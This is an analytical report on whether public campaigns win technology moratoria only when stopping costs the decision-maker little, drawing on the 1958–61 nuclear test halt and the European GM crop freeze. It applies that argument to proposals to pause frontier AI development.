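# Low Cost of Restraint as a Condition for Technology Moratoria Won by Public Campaigns

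## The two halts and the argument drawn from them

A technology moratorium, or halt, suspends the development, testing or sale of a technology when its makers could otherwise continue. Those who impose it mean it to be temporary, or at least open to review. Historians and activists credit public campaigns with the suspension of nuclear weapons tests by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union from 1958 to 1961, and with the European Union's freeze on new genetically modified crops from 1998 to 2004. Since 2023, when groups such as PauseAI began to demand a halt to the most capable artificial intelligence systems, people on both sides of that dispute have searched earlier halts for precedents. One argument holds that these two well-known halts are poor precedents because the governments concerned gave up little by stopping, whereas a halt to frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose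 models at a given time, and the work of building their successors) would require companies and states to give up a great deal.

### The nuclear test halt, 1958 to 1961

A nuclear test is the deliberate explosion of a nuclear device to learn how it behaves. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, lists the purposes of testing as understanding the physics of a weapon, measuring the effects of the explosion, refining new designs, checking the yield (the energy released), and finding faults in weapons already in service and certifying the repairs. Weapons laboratories also made calculations and ran experiments that involved no nuclear blast. A state that stops testing therefore keeps its existing bombs and much of its research, but loses one means of making better bombs.

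Before 1963 the two superpowers set off more than 550 nuclear devices in the atmosphere, by the National Security Archive's count. The explosions released radioactive material, and wind carried some of it away before it came down as fallout. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific contaminated a Japanese fishing boat about 130 kilometres away when the wind shifted. Its 23 sailors developed radiation sickness, and according to EBSCO, protests followed around the world. The danger also reached people far from any test site, because strontium-90, a radioactive product of the explosions that the body stores in bone much as it stores calcium, turned up in cow's milk.

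The best-known American campaign was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE. Norman Cousins, editor of the *Saturday Review*, and Clarence Pickett, a former head of a Quaker relief body, brought 27 prominent Americans together in New York in June 1957. That November SANE ran an advertisement in the *New York Times* with 48 signatures. According to History News Network's *An Anniversary to Celebrate If You Oppose War*, the signers wanted all nations to suspend testing at once as a first step toward wider disarmament, and by the summer of 1958 SANE had about 25,000 members in 130 chapters. A later advertisement, which Time's *How Sane the SANE?* described with some scepticism, had the narrower aim of getting readers to write to the president and Congress against the coming summer's tests at Eniwetok Atoll. In a separate appeal by scientists, the chemist Linus Pauling gave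 the United Nations a petition against testing in January 1958, signed by 9,235 scientists, according to the National Library of Medicine.

At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons, and the Eisenhower administration had to either follow suit or keep testing and look warlike to the rest of the world. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume III*, an official digest of the American documents, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles pressed for a halt over the objections of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme. That summer experts from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that monitors could effectively supervise a ban. On 22 August, in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, President Dwight Eisenhower (1958) offered to withhold American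 tests for one year from the start of treaty talks, which he proposed to open on 31 October, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. He would extend the halt year by year only if an inspection system was working and wider arms control was making progress.

The United States stopped testing on 31 October, with a test series unfinished, and Britain stopped too. The Soviet Union, which had resumed testing in September, did not stop at once. On 7 November, Eisenhower (1958) said in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that the new Soviet explosions released him from his offer, but that he would keep to it "for the time being". The Soviet Union then stopped testing, and the halt became reciprocal.

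The testing moratorium never had a treaty behind it, and the American pledge lapsed after fourteen months. At the end of December 1959, Eisenhower (1959) announced in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first. He added that weapons research and laboratory experiments would continue. From then until the late summer of 1961, each side refrained from testing only by choice.

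Meanwhile, the treaty talks stalled over inspections, especially how many times foreign inspectors could visit the sites of suspected underground explosions. American opinion had also turned in favor of testing. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* cites a July 1961 Gallup poll in which the public approved of testing by two to one. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced by radio that it would resume testing. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, intelligence had forewarned American officials, who were already drafting a response. The Soviet explosions began on 1 September. Four days later President John F. Kennedy (1961), in *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, ordered American tests underground and in the laboratory, "with no fallout". The first took place in Nevada on 15 September, according to a newspaper report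 in Papers Past, New Zealand's archive of old newspapers. The halt had lasted a little under three years. In 1963 the three governments signed a treaty that banned tests in the air, in space and under water but left underground tests legal.

### The European halt on new GM crops, 1998 to 2004

A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant into which scientists have inserted genes in the laboratory, whereas traditional breeders cross one plant with another. The most common GM crops survive a weedkiller that kills the plants around them, or make their own insecticide. American farmers began to sow them widely in the mid-1990s. In the European Union, a company needed an approval valid in all member states before it could market a new GM crop for planting or import. The company applied through one national government, and if other governments objected, the member states voted.

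The EU stopped approving new GM crops after 1998 without passing a law against them. In June 1999 the governments of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling GM products and tracing them through the food chain. Together they had enough votes to deny an application the majority it needed. This was a de facto moratorium, a halt that works through refusal to act rather than a formal ban. Existing approvals remained in force, and Europe kept importing GM soya for animal feed. The moratorium ended in May 2004, a month after the new labelling rules took effect, when the European Commission approved a GM sweetcorn for sale as food. Some writers date it more narrowly, including Charlie Harrison (2023), whose survey of protests against technologies, *Efficacy of AI Activism*, gives 1999 to 2002.

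Harrison describes the campaign behind the freeze as a coalition of environmental groups, consumer advocates, farmers and religious bodies, with no single organisation at its centre. They wanted governments to stop approving GM crops, supermarkets to stop selling GM ingredients, and labels on whatever remained. On Harrison's reading, they spoke less about the probability of harm than about injustice, and they targeted particular firms, calling the American seed company Monsanto "Monsatan". Public opinion swung against GM food between 1996 and 1999. In the same years, mad cow disease and Dolly the cloned sheep, though unrelated to GM crops, made people readier to distrust what science and industry did with animals and food. Green parties sat in the governing coalitions of France and Germany. Monsanto spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign, to little effect.

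### The argument in four premises

These two episodes serve as evidence for a general claim about campaigns, which the argument then applies to AI. The argument's central term, the cost of restraint, means what the decision-maker expects to lose by stopping, after counting what it keeps and what rivals gain. The decision-maker is the person or body whose choice starts or ends the halt, such as a president, a council of ministers or a company board.

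1. The test halt was cheap for Washington.
2. The GM halt was cheap for European governments.
3. Campaigns win halts only where restraint is cheap for the decision-maker.
4. A halt to frontier AI is not cheap.

So a campaign is unlikely to win a halt to frontier AI unless that changes.

Statements from the time support the first premise. PeaceVoice's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World* quotes Dulles's warning to Eisenhower that "the slight military gains" from further tests would be "outweighed by the political losses". Nearly three years into the halt, on the day after the Soviet Union announced its return to testing, Kennedy (1961) called the American stockpile "wholly adequate" for the country's defence in *White House Statement Following the President's Meeting With the National Security Council*. But he was responding to what he called blackmail and had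 good reason to sound confident. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that the halt was delaying new weapons and endangering national security. The case for the second premise is that European farmers grew very little GM produce and the company with the most to lose was American.

The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which the two halts cannot establish by themselves. Under this premise, low cost is necessary for a campaign to win a halt, so campaigns may fail to win any number of low-cost halts but cannot win a costly one. The two low-cost successes are consistent with the premise, but they would be just as consistent with a world in which campaigns win costly halts every few years and nobody has listed them. Testing the premise requires cases in which the halt demanded was costly. Failed campaigns for such halts would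 support it, and one clear success would refute it. The conclusion is worded as "unlikely" rather than the strictly logical "impossible" because premise 3 is a generalisation from a small number of episodes.

It is also unclear what "cheap" includes. Dulles was comparing the military loss from stopping with the political loss from continuing, and protesters had done much to create the political loss. The historian Lawrence Wittner, whose argument the Wilson Center summarises, credits anti-nuclear activism and public opinion with the 1958 moratorium. That is compatible with premise 1, since public pressure may have sufficed because the government had so little to lose by stopping. But if a campaign can also reduce what a government loses by stopping, for instance by getting rivals to stop as well, then whether restraint is "cheap" depends partly on the campaign, and "unless that changes" becomes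 the most important part of the conclusion.

### Suleyman, Harrison and Samin

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, is more broadly pessimistic. In *The Coming Wave* (2023) he asks whether humanity has ever said no to a general-purpose technology, one that spreads through the whole economy and gives rise to further inventions, and answers that "proliferation is the default". His evidence, as Harrison reports it, is a series of refusals that did not last. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, Japan's shoguns closed the country for almost three centuries, and imperial China turned away British manufactures, but all of them eventually gave in. In his account, modern bans have worked little better, since states routinely violate the one on chemical weapons. He allows that nuclear weapons may be an exception, but notes that they are extraordinarily hard to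 build. His proposals accordingly include an Apollo-style programme of safety research but not slowing AI down.

Suleyman's claim is about what happens to technologies in the long run, while premise 3 is about what campaigns can get from a particular government. Harrison's first objection rests on this difference. Even if every useful technology eventually spreads, a halt may last a year, a decade or, as in Japan, centuries, and a short one might be enough for safety. He also thinks Suleyman compares AI with the wrong technologies. Individual tinkerers developed electricity and the telephone, whereas a handful of very large companies build frontier AI amid a rivalry between the United States and China. Harrison would rather compare technologies by who drives them, their commercial and strategic value, and why people want them restrained. On that basis he picks seven, including nuclear weapons,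 nuclear power and GM crops, and concludes that activists have beaten strong corporate lobbies and that geopolitical incentives are "not overriding".

If that is right, premise 3 is false. Harrison says that he researched most of the cases for only two to four hours each and had taken part in AI protests himself, and he warns that causes are hard to prove in social science. His estimates are also rough. For the European GM freeze, he puts the probability with the protests 30 to 50 percentage points above the probability without them. He adopted this definition of effect only after a reader, Jobst Heitzig, pointed out that the original one treated every halt that happened as certain once people protested. These estimates also measure how much the protests mattered, and a campaign can matter a great deal to a halt that requires the government to give up almost nothing. His cases do not include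 the 1958 test halt.

In December 2023 Mikhail Samin objected in the comments under Harrison's post. He shares the protesters' fear and wants AI that could kill everyone to be prevented worldwide. But he argued that no earlier campaign had faced companies able to spend "potentially dozens of billions of dollars on lobbying", and that policymakers had not seen any of the earlier technologies as uniquely important to national competitiveness. He compared AI to the railways. He thought politicians would come to see it as they saw CFCs, the industrial gases that damaged the ozone layer, only if there were a clear scientific consensus that it threatens human existence. In his view, protesters who drew their lessons from GM crops and nuclear power could do real harm if officials heard only that the public disliked a useful technology.

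Harrison replied two months later that what an industry could spend is different from what it does spend. The whole technology sector spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on lobbying, he wrote, and AI's part of that was no greater than what biotechnology firms had spent on GM crops. He added that German energy companies had stood to make roughly €73 billion in extra profit from running their nuclear plants longer, but still lost it. Some Swedish politicians had thought the bomb uniquely important to their country, he wrote, and Ronald Reagan's security advisers had resisted arms control, but he agreed that AI matters more strategically than any of these, if that was what Samin meant. Samin replied that technology lobbying in the United States came to $957 million in 2023, and that AI accounted for less than that.

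Harrison had the stronger case on lobbying when he wrote, since Samin's own figure is a small fraction of the tens of billions Harrison had in mind. The sums in the industry have since grown, which favors Samin. Harrison took OpenAI to be worth around $30 billion, and in March 2025 the company announced a single funding round of up to $40 billion. But the argument is about what a government gives up by halting frontier AI, and lobbying is only a symptom of that. The government would lose the revenue or the advantage over a rival that it expected from the technology even if the companies never hired a lobbyist. Harrison's concession on strategic weight therefore matters more to premise 4 than his point about spending.

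Samin also doubted whether Europe had a GM moratorium, since it imported many GM products and grew one GM crop. Harrison answered that he meant the freeze on new approvals, and noted that Europe plants 0.1 million hectares of GM crops each year, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. He said he had not known that Europe imported GM crops. This oversight matters to the argument from cost, because a government that can keep buying a product from abroad gives up much less when it stops approving new varieties at home.

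## What the cost of restraint is and how to measure it

The cost of restraint is the decision-maker's own expected loss from a halt. It leaves out other people's losses, which can be very different in size and make up much of what people usually mean by the cost of a halt. When European governments stopped approving new GM crops, a seed company lost sales it had expected, farmers lost a choice of seed, and the ministers who blocked the approvals ran some political risk. The argument from low cost concerns only the ministers' risk.

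### Whose loss, and when

A firm's lost profits or a country's lost growth affects the decision only to the extent that it reaches the person who decides, through votes, donations, tax revenue or that person's own convictions. Politicians also differ in which losses they notice. Writing about GM crops in *The Political Economy of Biotechnology*, Zilberman, Graff and colleagues (2015) distinguish members of the executive, who look at national output and food security, from regional representatives, who look at the well-being of their region. A halt can therefore cause a country large losses that have little effect on its government. Graff, Hochman and colleagues (2015) point out that when many consumers and small farmers share the gains from a technology, each has too little at stake to learn the details and organise, whereas a few large companies have a strong incentive to lobby. A halt that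 does little harm to the country can also matter a great deal to a minister if it closes the largest employer in their constituency.

Decision-makers act on an estimate of the loss, which may be wrong. In 2012 Californians voted on Proposition 37, which would have required labels on GM food. According to Zilberman and colleagues, 80 per cent of consumers supported it at first, but a majority voted against it after opponents ran advertisements about the expense of labelling. The advertisements raised the cost that voters expected, and because the measure failed, nobody learned what it would have cost. An explanation of a past halt therefore has to use the losses that decision-makers foresaw, even if historians later calculate that the true loss was far larger or smaller.

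A state that gives up a new weapon loses the use of it and also loses ground to any rival that builds one. If both states stop, each still lacks the weapon, but neither falls behind the other. For armaments, and for markets in which the leader takes most of the sales, the loss of position may be much larger than the loss of use. The loss of position can even be negative, since a state that is ahead may welcome a halt that binds everyone and keeps its rivals from catching up.

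### A rule for when a decision-maker stops

These distinctions fit into a simple inequality. A decision-maker stops when

K + R > F − S + L

where the letters stand for these quantities:

- F is the gain forgone, meaning everything the decision-maker expected to get from going on.
- S is the part of that gain which stock in hand and substitutes preserve. Stock in hand means weapons, data or products that the decision-maker already has and can still use during the halt.
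- L is the loss to rivals who continue.
- K is the cost of continuing that a campaign imposes, such as lost votes, boycotts or the anger of allies.
- R is the value that the decision-maker places on averting the harm, whether or not anyone protests.

The right-hand side, F − S + L, is the cost of restraint, and the left-hand side is the cost of continuing. Warheads, votes and children's health have no common unit, so the sum only represents a judgement that politicians make in their heads. When Dulles warned Eisenhower, he was comparing K with F − S, and when Kennedy called the American stockpile adequate, he was making a claim about S. F also grows with every year of a halt, so Eisenhower's offer to stop for one year at a time kept F small and left him free to reconsider.

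In this invented example, a government expects to gain 100 from continuing with a technology. If it stopped, its existing stock and substitutes would preserve 60 of that gain, and it would lose 30 to a rival that carried on alone. Protest and the government's own worry about the harm together come to 50.

| | Unilateral halt | Reciprocal halt |
|---|---|---|
| Gain forgone (F) | 100 | 100 |
| Preserved by stock and substitutes (S) | 60 | 60 |
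| Loss to rivals (L) | 30 | 0 |
| Cost of restraint (F − S + L) | 70 | 40 |
| Cost of continuing (K + R) | 50 | 50 |
| Result | The government continues | The government stops |

The technology, the campaign and the danger are the same in both columns. Only the rival's conduct differs, and it decides the matter.

A rival's promise to stop does not reduce L to zero, because the rival may cheat. If the government puts the chance of secret cheating at p, and would lose the full 30 if the rival cheated, the expected loss to rivals is 30p and the cost of restraint is 40 + 30p. This stays below 50 only while p is less than one third. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes violations that followed the great naval powers' agreement in the 1920s to limit their warships. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* exceeded its announced size by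 20 per cent, and two American aircraft carriers came to nearly 36,000 tons under a limit of 33,000. The United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. Inspection matters in arms talks partly because a government that can catch cheating early can put p, and hence L, much lower.

For low cost to be a precondition in premise 3, the claim that campaigns win halts only where restraint is cheap, "cheap" needs a limit that doesn't depend on K + R. If the campaign in the example grows until K + R reaches 75, the government stops even unilaterally, at a cost of 70, because the inequality sets no fixed limit on the cost. If "cheap" only means "less than K + R", then every halt that a decision-maker freely chooses is cheap by definition, and premise 3 is trivially true.

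Premise 3 must assume that K + R has a ceiling in order to make a claim about the world. Suppose the strongest realistic campaign, together with the most alarm the evidence could justify, would bring K + R to 60. A campaign could then win a halt that costs 40 or 55, but not one that costs 70. Low cost is a precondition only in the sense that the cost must be below this ceiling. A cost of 55 is hardly low in the ordinary sense, since it takes away more than half of what the government hoped to gain. The premise therefore allows campaigns to win costly halts, but doesn't specify how costly they can be.

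Two low-cost halts show only that the ceiling lies somewhere above what those halts cost. The ceiling must also differ between decision-makers, since an elected president can lose office, a company board can lose customers, and a government that forbids protest can keep K close to zero. R is harder to cap than K, because a president convinced that a technology would kill everyone, himself included, would put R above any possible gain. In these terms, Samin's remark about the need for a clear scientific consensus is a claim about how high R can go without one.

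### Theories that weigh similar costs

Four bodies of research, on protest, the environment, treaties and biotechnology, contain versions of this comparison. The closest to the question of campaigns is by the political scientist Joseph Luders (2010), who asks why movements succeed or fail in the *Conclusion* to *The Civil Rights Movement and the Logic of Social Change*. He argues that the outcome depends on the movement's target, meaning whoever can grant the demand, and on two costs that the movement imposes on it. Disruption costs are the target's losses from the movement's actions, and concession costs are the losses it expects from giving in. The relative size of the two generally predicts the target's response. Disruption cost corresponds to K, and concession cost to F − S + L.

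Turner and De Fazio's *Vacillators or Resisters?* distinguishes four ways a target responds to a movement, depending on the disruption it faces and the cost of conceding. The target accommodates the movement when disruption is high and concession costs are low, and resists when disruption is low and concession costs are high. When both are low, it follows local custom. When both are high, it vacillates between token concessions, negotiation and repression.

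The last of these complicates premise 3. On Luders's account, a target under heavy pressure to do something expensive gives way in part rather than simply refusing. Such a concession might be a temporary suspension with exceptions. In the invented example, the government could exempt activities worth 25 from a unilateral halt. S would rise to 85, the cost of restraint would fall to 45, and campaigners would win a narrower halt even though they could not have won a complete one.

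Turner and De Fazio tested the model on Northern Ireland, where the civil rights movement of 1968 demanded fair allocation of public housing and an equal vote in local elections. In November, after police had beaten marchers in Derry in front of television cameras and the British government had applied pressure, Prime Minister Terence O'Neill announced a five-point plan. It promised fairer housing and an official to hear complaints but not universal suffrage in local elections, which is roughly how a vacillator would behave. His home affairs minister, William Craig, fits the model less well. He faced high costs whether he gave in or resisted, so under the model he should have wavered. Yet he opposed the movement throughout, and continued to for years after losing his cabinet post. Turner and De Fazio conclude that the model should also include the emotional and ideological costs of giving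 in.

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta developed a similar scheme in 1994 to explain which states press for strict environmental treaties. As they restate it in *National Self-interest* (2002), a government weighs its abatement cost, the expense of cutting pollution, against its ecological vulnerability, the damage that the pollution does to it. States with low costs and high vulnerability push for strict rules, and states with high costs and low vulnerability stall. States where both are low stand by, and states where both are high fall in between. Abatement cost corresponds to the cost of restraint in this report, and vulnerability corresponds to R. The scheme has no separate term for protest, though Sprinz and Vaahtoranta allow that public concern may shape what a state wants.

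It largely predicted how states behaved in the negotiations over the ozone layer, but for acid rain it explained only the states that pushed for action. Ian Rowlands applied it to climate policy in 24 countries, and 11 behaved as it predicted. Guessing at random among his three kinds of response would have got about eight right. Yasuko Kawashima interviewed experts about climate policy in five industrial countries, and they told her that leaders in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan had pushed for cuts regardless of the cost or the scientific evidence. No calculation of costs can fully explain leaders like these, or people like Craig, who ignored the cost of refusing.

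Some scholars suggested to Sprinz and Vaahtoranta that abatement cost alone would explain a country's policy. They replied that cost without vulnerability could not explain why a country ever accepts an expensive remedy. Finland, for instance, has been willing to pay to control pollution in neighbouring parts of Russia because the pollution harms Finland. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how badly it had damaged their own forests. In both cases R played the role that premise 3 gives to low cost. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta add that a government responds to the risk it perceives, so R can rise even when the environment does not change.

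Downs and his co-authors argue that states keep most of their treaties because most treaties ask little of them. They were responding to legal scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes, who had observed that states mostly comply even though hardly anyone punishes violations, and had inferred that punishment matters little. Downs and his co-authors object that states choose which treaties to sign. They compare the inference to that of a school board member who finds that orchestras make no more mistakes after a cut in rehearsals, but doesn't notice that they have switched to easier music. They propose measuring a treaty by its depth, the extent to which it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

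Several celebrated agreements are shallow by this measure. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze land-based missile launchers at about the number the two sides had already built or were building. Its successor would have let the number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. According to economists cited by Downs and colleagues, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted CFCs, mostly formalized cuts that the polluting countries were prepared to make anyway.

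All this resembles premise 3, but Downs and colleagues conclude instead that deep agreements need strong enforcement. They illustrate this with two states that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent if they had no treaty. Either state gains by breaking a treaty until the other punishes it by raising tariffs again. In their calculation, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if a cheat can expect two periods of punishment. Deeper cuts tempt states more and so need longer punishment, and even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than 37.19 per cent. This is the kind of ceiling that premise 3 requires, calculated for one imaginary case, and it is lower when enforcement is weaker. Downs and colleagues point to world trade, where deeper tariff cuts in the 1990s came together with a new organisation whose members could no longer block rulings against themselves.

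Critics of Downs and colleagues can point to the treaties at the end of the Cold War, which eliminated a whole class of missiles in Europe and cut strategic warheads by 40 per cent without any provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues admit that such agreements exist but doubt that these were as deep as they look, because the comparison is with what the Soviet Union would have built without the treaties, and the Soviet system was collapsing.

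The vote rule of Gregory Graff, Gal Hochman and David Zilberman deals directly with GM crops. As Zilberman and colleagues summarise it, a voter supports a ban if the environmental benefit he perceives is worth more to him than the extra he would pay for food. An elected official supports a ban if he would gain more political and financial support from groups in favour than he would lose from groups against. Officials give these groups different weights, and media reports affect how everyone judges the consequences.

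The vote rule explains why the cost of restraint is a cost to the decision-maker. The official counts support, so economic harm matters only if it leads someone it hurts to withdraw support. Competing interest groups in the GM dispute therefore did much to determine the cost for European governments. Unless R is a separate term, the rule doesn't account for an official who would vote for a ban because he thinks the crops are dangerous, even if it hurt his career.

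### How to avoid reasoning in a circle

These comparisons all risk circular reasoning. A historian may infer that stopping had a low cost because a government stopped, then cite the case as evidence that governments stop only when the cost is low. This reasoning can fit any halt. If a government gives up something obviously valuable, the historian can always find an existing stockpile that made up for it, or decide that politicians cared less than they claimed. Turner and De Fazio's proposal to add emotional and ideological costs carries the same risk. If the only evidence for Craig's ideological cost is that he refused to give way, the cost doesn't explain his refusal.

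Downs and colleagues faced a related problem when they asked whether states avoid difficult treaties. They could not observe the treaties that states had considered and dropped, and they thought any attempt to estimate what these were like would be "hopelessly circular". They therefore compared each treaty with conditions when the parties signed it, or with the trend of the years before, and admitted that both estimates are crude.

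Campaigners choose what to demand. SANE asked for an end to nuclear tests as a first step toward disarmament, a much smaller demand than disarmament itself. If campaigns tend to demand what they think they can get, most of the halts they win will be low-cost even in a world where they could have won high-cost ones. A list of low-cost successes is therefore weak evidence that low cost was necessary.

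The remedy is to measure the cost without looking at the outcome. Estimates made before the decision are the best evidence, because the people who made them did not know the outcome. Turner and De Fazio used cabinet minutes and official letters in this way. Memoirs are less reliable, because a minister who chose restraint has reason to recall that he gave up little or that he was brave. Even documents from the time need care, because officials exaggerate dangers they want to avoid. Craig banned marches in Derry for a month on grounds of public order, but the police wrote in a letter that they had not advised a ban.

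Money at stake is easier to check, because sales, past investments and budgets for the coming years exist whatever the government later decides. One example is the extra profit that German energy companies expected from their nuclear plants. But these sums measure what firms stand to lose, so a researcher still has to show how much of the loss would reach the government, for instance through taxes, jobs in marginal districts or court claims.

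Demands for compensation can help measure the cost of restraint. A ministry that insists on a larger laboratory budget before it accepts a halt, or a company that asks for subsidies, puts a price on its loss. The amount they finally accept is a better guide than the amount they first demand, because people who bargain ask for more than they need. Those who are free to refuse will not settle for less than they expect to lose, so the settlement is an upper limit on their expected loss. If the decision-maker pays the compensation, it becomes part of the decision-maker's own cost of restraint.

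Recorded dissent is evidence of losses that nobody quantified. If senior advisers objected to a halt in writing, or someone resigned over it, the halt probably involved some loss. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's objections to the test moratorium are therefore evidence against premise 1, although generals may feel a military loss much more strongly than the president who overrules them.

These measures will sometimes give different results, and "low" needs a scale whichever one is used. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta classed a country as low-cost by comparing it with other countries facing the same pollution, so a low cost for cutting CFCs and a low cost for cutting sulphur might be different amounts. They suggest putting the scores for many environmental problems on a common scale. The low-cost argument needs such a scale even more, because it compares bombs, crops and computer programs. Money as a share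 of national income is one candidate, though it would capture little of what a general fears from a halt to testing.

K and R also need independent measures, such as opinion polls, membership figures, election results and the warnings scientists gave at the time. Polls alone can lead a government to overestimate how much expense voters would accept. In research that Zilberman and colleagues cite, 40 per cent of Californians said they would vote to ban pesticides, but only 15 per cent of consumers would pay extra for food grown without them.

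Measuring both sides of the inequality makes failed campaigns informative too. A failed campaign for a high-cost halt supports premise 3 only if the pressure was strong, since a few hundred protesters would probably have failed to win a low-cost halt as well. If strong pressure failed to win a low-cost halt, that counts against the inequality itself.

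## What Washington expected to lose by stopping nuclear tests

Months before Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear testing, his advisers wrote down what they expected the United States to lose from a halt. The American government has since declassified many of their papers. Although the advisers disagreed, their estimates are a fair test of premise 1, the claim that Washington gave up little by stopping, because the advisers did not know how the halt would turn out.

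### The stockpile and the Hardtack tests

The United States had about 7,300 nuclear warheads in 1958, according to a Defense Department count declassified later. Outside estimates put the Soviet stockpile below 1,000. By the time the halt began, the United States had exploded nearly 200 devices and the Soviet Union fewer than half as many. In *Nuclear Testing*, a memorandum of 13 March 1958, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the defence secretary that the United States led in both weapons and bomb material, and could keep that lead until about 1964 if a halt applied only to testing. Factories could continue to build warheads of existing designs, and by 1961 the American stockpile had roughly tripled.

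About 70 of the American explosions belonged to Hardtack, a series that began in the Pacific in the spring of 1958. The laboratories carried out about half of the series in Nevada in the seven weeks before the halt. Almost everyone who advised Eisenhower, including those who wanted to stop testing, thought that Hardtack should come before a halt. The Joint Chiefs did not want to discuss a halt with Moscow until Hardtack's most important shots had succeeded. So the United States had the results it most wanted before it stopped, and gave up whatever later tests would have added.

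### The scientists' estimates

In January 1958 the president's National Security Council ordered a study of what each superpower would lose by a complete halt to nuclear tests. Hans Bethe, a physicist at Cornell University, chaired a group of eleven from the weapons laboratories, the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and the CIA. At the end of March the National Security Council Ad Hoc Working Group, usually called the Bethe panel, predicted that by the end of the year the United States would have tested designs weighing from 100 to 20,000 pounds and would lead in nearly all weight classes of warhead. Its heavy warheads were already close to the maximum explosive power for their weight, so more tests would improve them little. More tests could still greatly improve light hydrogen warheads, notably for Polaris, a submarine-launched missile that the navy was developing.

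The panel expected Soviet designers to improve faster than American ones after 1958 because they were behind. If both sides kept testing indefinitely, they would end up with comparable warheads. The panel weighed this apparent argument for a halt against what each country needed its warheads for. The United States needed lighter warheads because it wanted a missile that could fly 1,500 miles, while the Soviet Union seemed to be developing one with a range of about 1,000, and because Soviet long-range rockets could lift more. The United States also wanted small weapons to offset the larger armies of the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union's warheads were inferior, but it would probably have ones for most of its major needs by the end of the year.

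The panel could not agree whether a halt would be a net military gain or loss. James Killian, the president's science adviser, explained in the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Transmittal of Report* (1958) that a full answer would have required Defense Department studies that did not yet exist. All eleven members concurred in the report, at least one with reservations. According to *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, the source notes to Gregg Herken's *Brotherhood of the Bomb*, General Herbert Loper of the Pentagon strongly dissented. Bethe later recalled that when he presented the findings, most of the generals and cabinet members listened in "stony silence" and only Dulles asked questions.

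Killian's committee, a group of scientists who advised the president directly, met at an air force base in Puerto Rico from 8 to 10 April. Brotherhood of the Bomb quotes the committee's conclusion that a halt after the Hardtack test series would leave the United States with a "technical advantage for a few years, which will otherwise be lost". The committee wanted an agreement as soon as possible after the series ended. If Soviet designers would learn more than American ones from further testing, they would lose more from a halt. In the terms of the inequality, the committee thought that L, the loss to rivals, was negative in a reciprocal halt, as it could be for whoever leads in AI.

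State Department officials used this argument in August against a rival plan from the AEC. Edward Teller, the physicist who had championed the hydrogen bomb, and the AEC commissioner Willard Libby had suggested that each superpower limit the fallout leaving its test sites to one megaton's worth of fission a year, or that both ban such fallout and test underground, much as the 1963 treaty later allowed. Christian Herter sent Killian the department's reasons for wanting a full suspension instead (*Letter From Acting Secretary of State Herter to the President’s Special Assistant*). Philip Farley, the department's disarmament adviser, wrote that the Soviet Union would reject the AEC plan and keep exploiting the issue in its propaganda, and that inspectors would struggle to enforce a fallout limit. A suspension, by contrast, "could freeze our present weapons advantage".

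Farley listed this among several benefits, along with inspection inside the Soviet Union and a check on countries that did not yet have the bomb. He said the "most important" benefit was that a suspension would counter the image of a militaristic United States. Killian answered that the choice depended on the aim. The State Department's plan would ease tension and hold back Soviet weapons, while the AEC's would let American research continue and partly calm public fears about fallout.

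The strongest statement of the military case for stopping came from Killian's office. In *Memorandum From Keeny to Goodpaster*, Spurgeon Keeny sent the president's staff secretary a paper which held that Hardtack had met "essentially all important military requirements". It argued that more tests would improve American weapons but not the American position relative to the Soviet one. It also held that the difficulty in missile defence lay in electronics, and that better guidance would improve attack much more than bigger explosions would. But the office headed the paper "Principal arguments for a test cessation", so it presented one side's case, not a balanced estimate.

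### The case that a halt would be costly

Donald Quarles set out the Pentagon's view for Bethe's panel in March, in *Memorandum From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Quarles) to the Chairman*. He accepted the estimates of American and Soviet warheads and agreed that the Soviet Union would catch up more slowly without testing, but he denied that a lead in warhead design measured military strength. Soviet missiles with poorer warheads, he argued, could be just as effective if they carried more weight, flew more accurately or were more numerous.

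He then named the programmes that a halt would abort or drastically limit:

- studies of explosions at very high altitude, which designers needed for defence against missiles
- a second generation of long-range missiles, cheaper and quicker to fire
- economical warheads for troops in the field and for air defence
- "clean" weapons, which produce less fallout, at low and middle yields
- weapons that combined complete safety against accidental nuclear explosion with protection against detonating too early

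The first two mattered most to him. The Soviet Union could choose when to attack, so the United States had to be able to retaliate after absorbing a first blow. He thought that until tests had settled these two problems, the government should refuse to stop testing unless the halt was part of a wider agreement with "very large compensating advantages".

The Joint Chiefs rated the Soviet position higher than Bethe's panel did. In their March memorandum they predicted that a halt after Hardtack would leave the Soviet Union at least equal to the United States in weapons technology. They also expected it to match the United States in numbers by about 1964, and feared that its ability to strike first would then make it supreme. They conceded that they had no specific intelligence on Soviet weapons and could only judge them by American ones.

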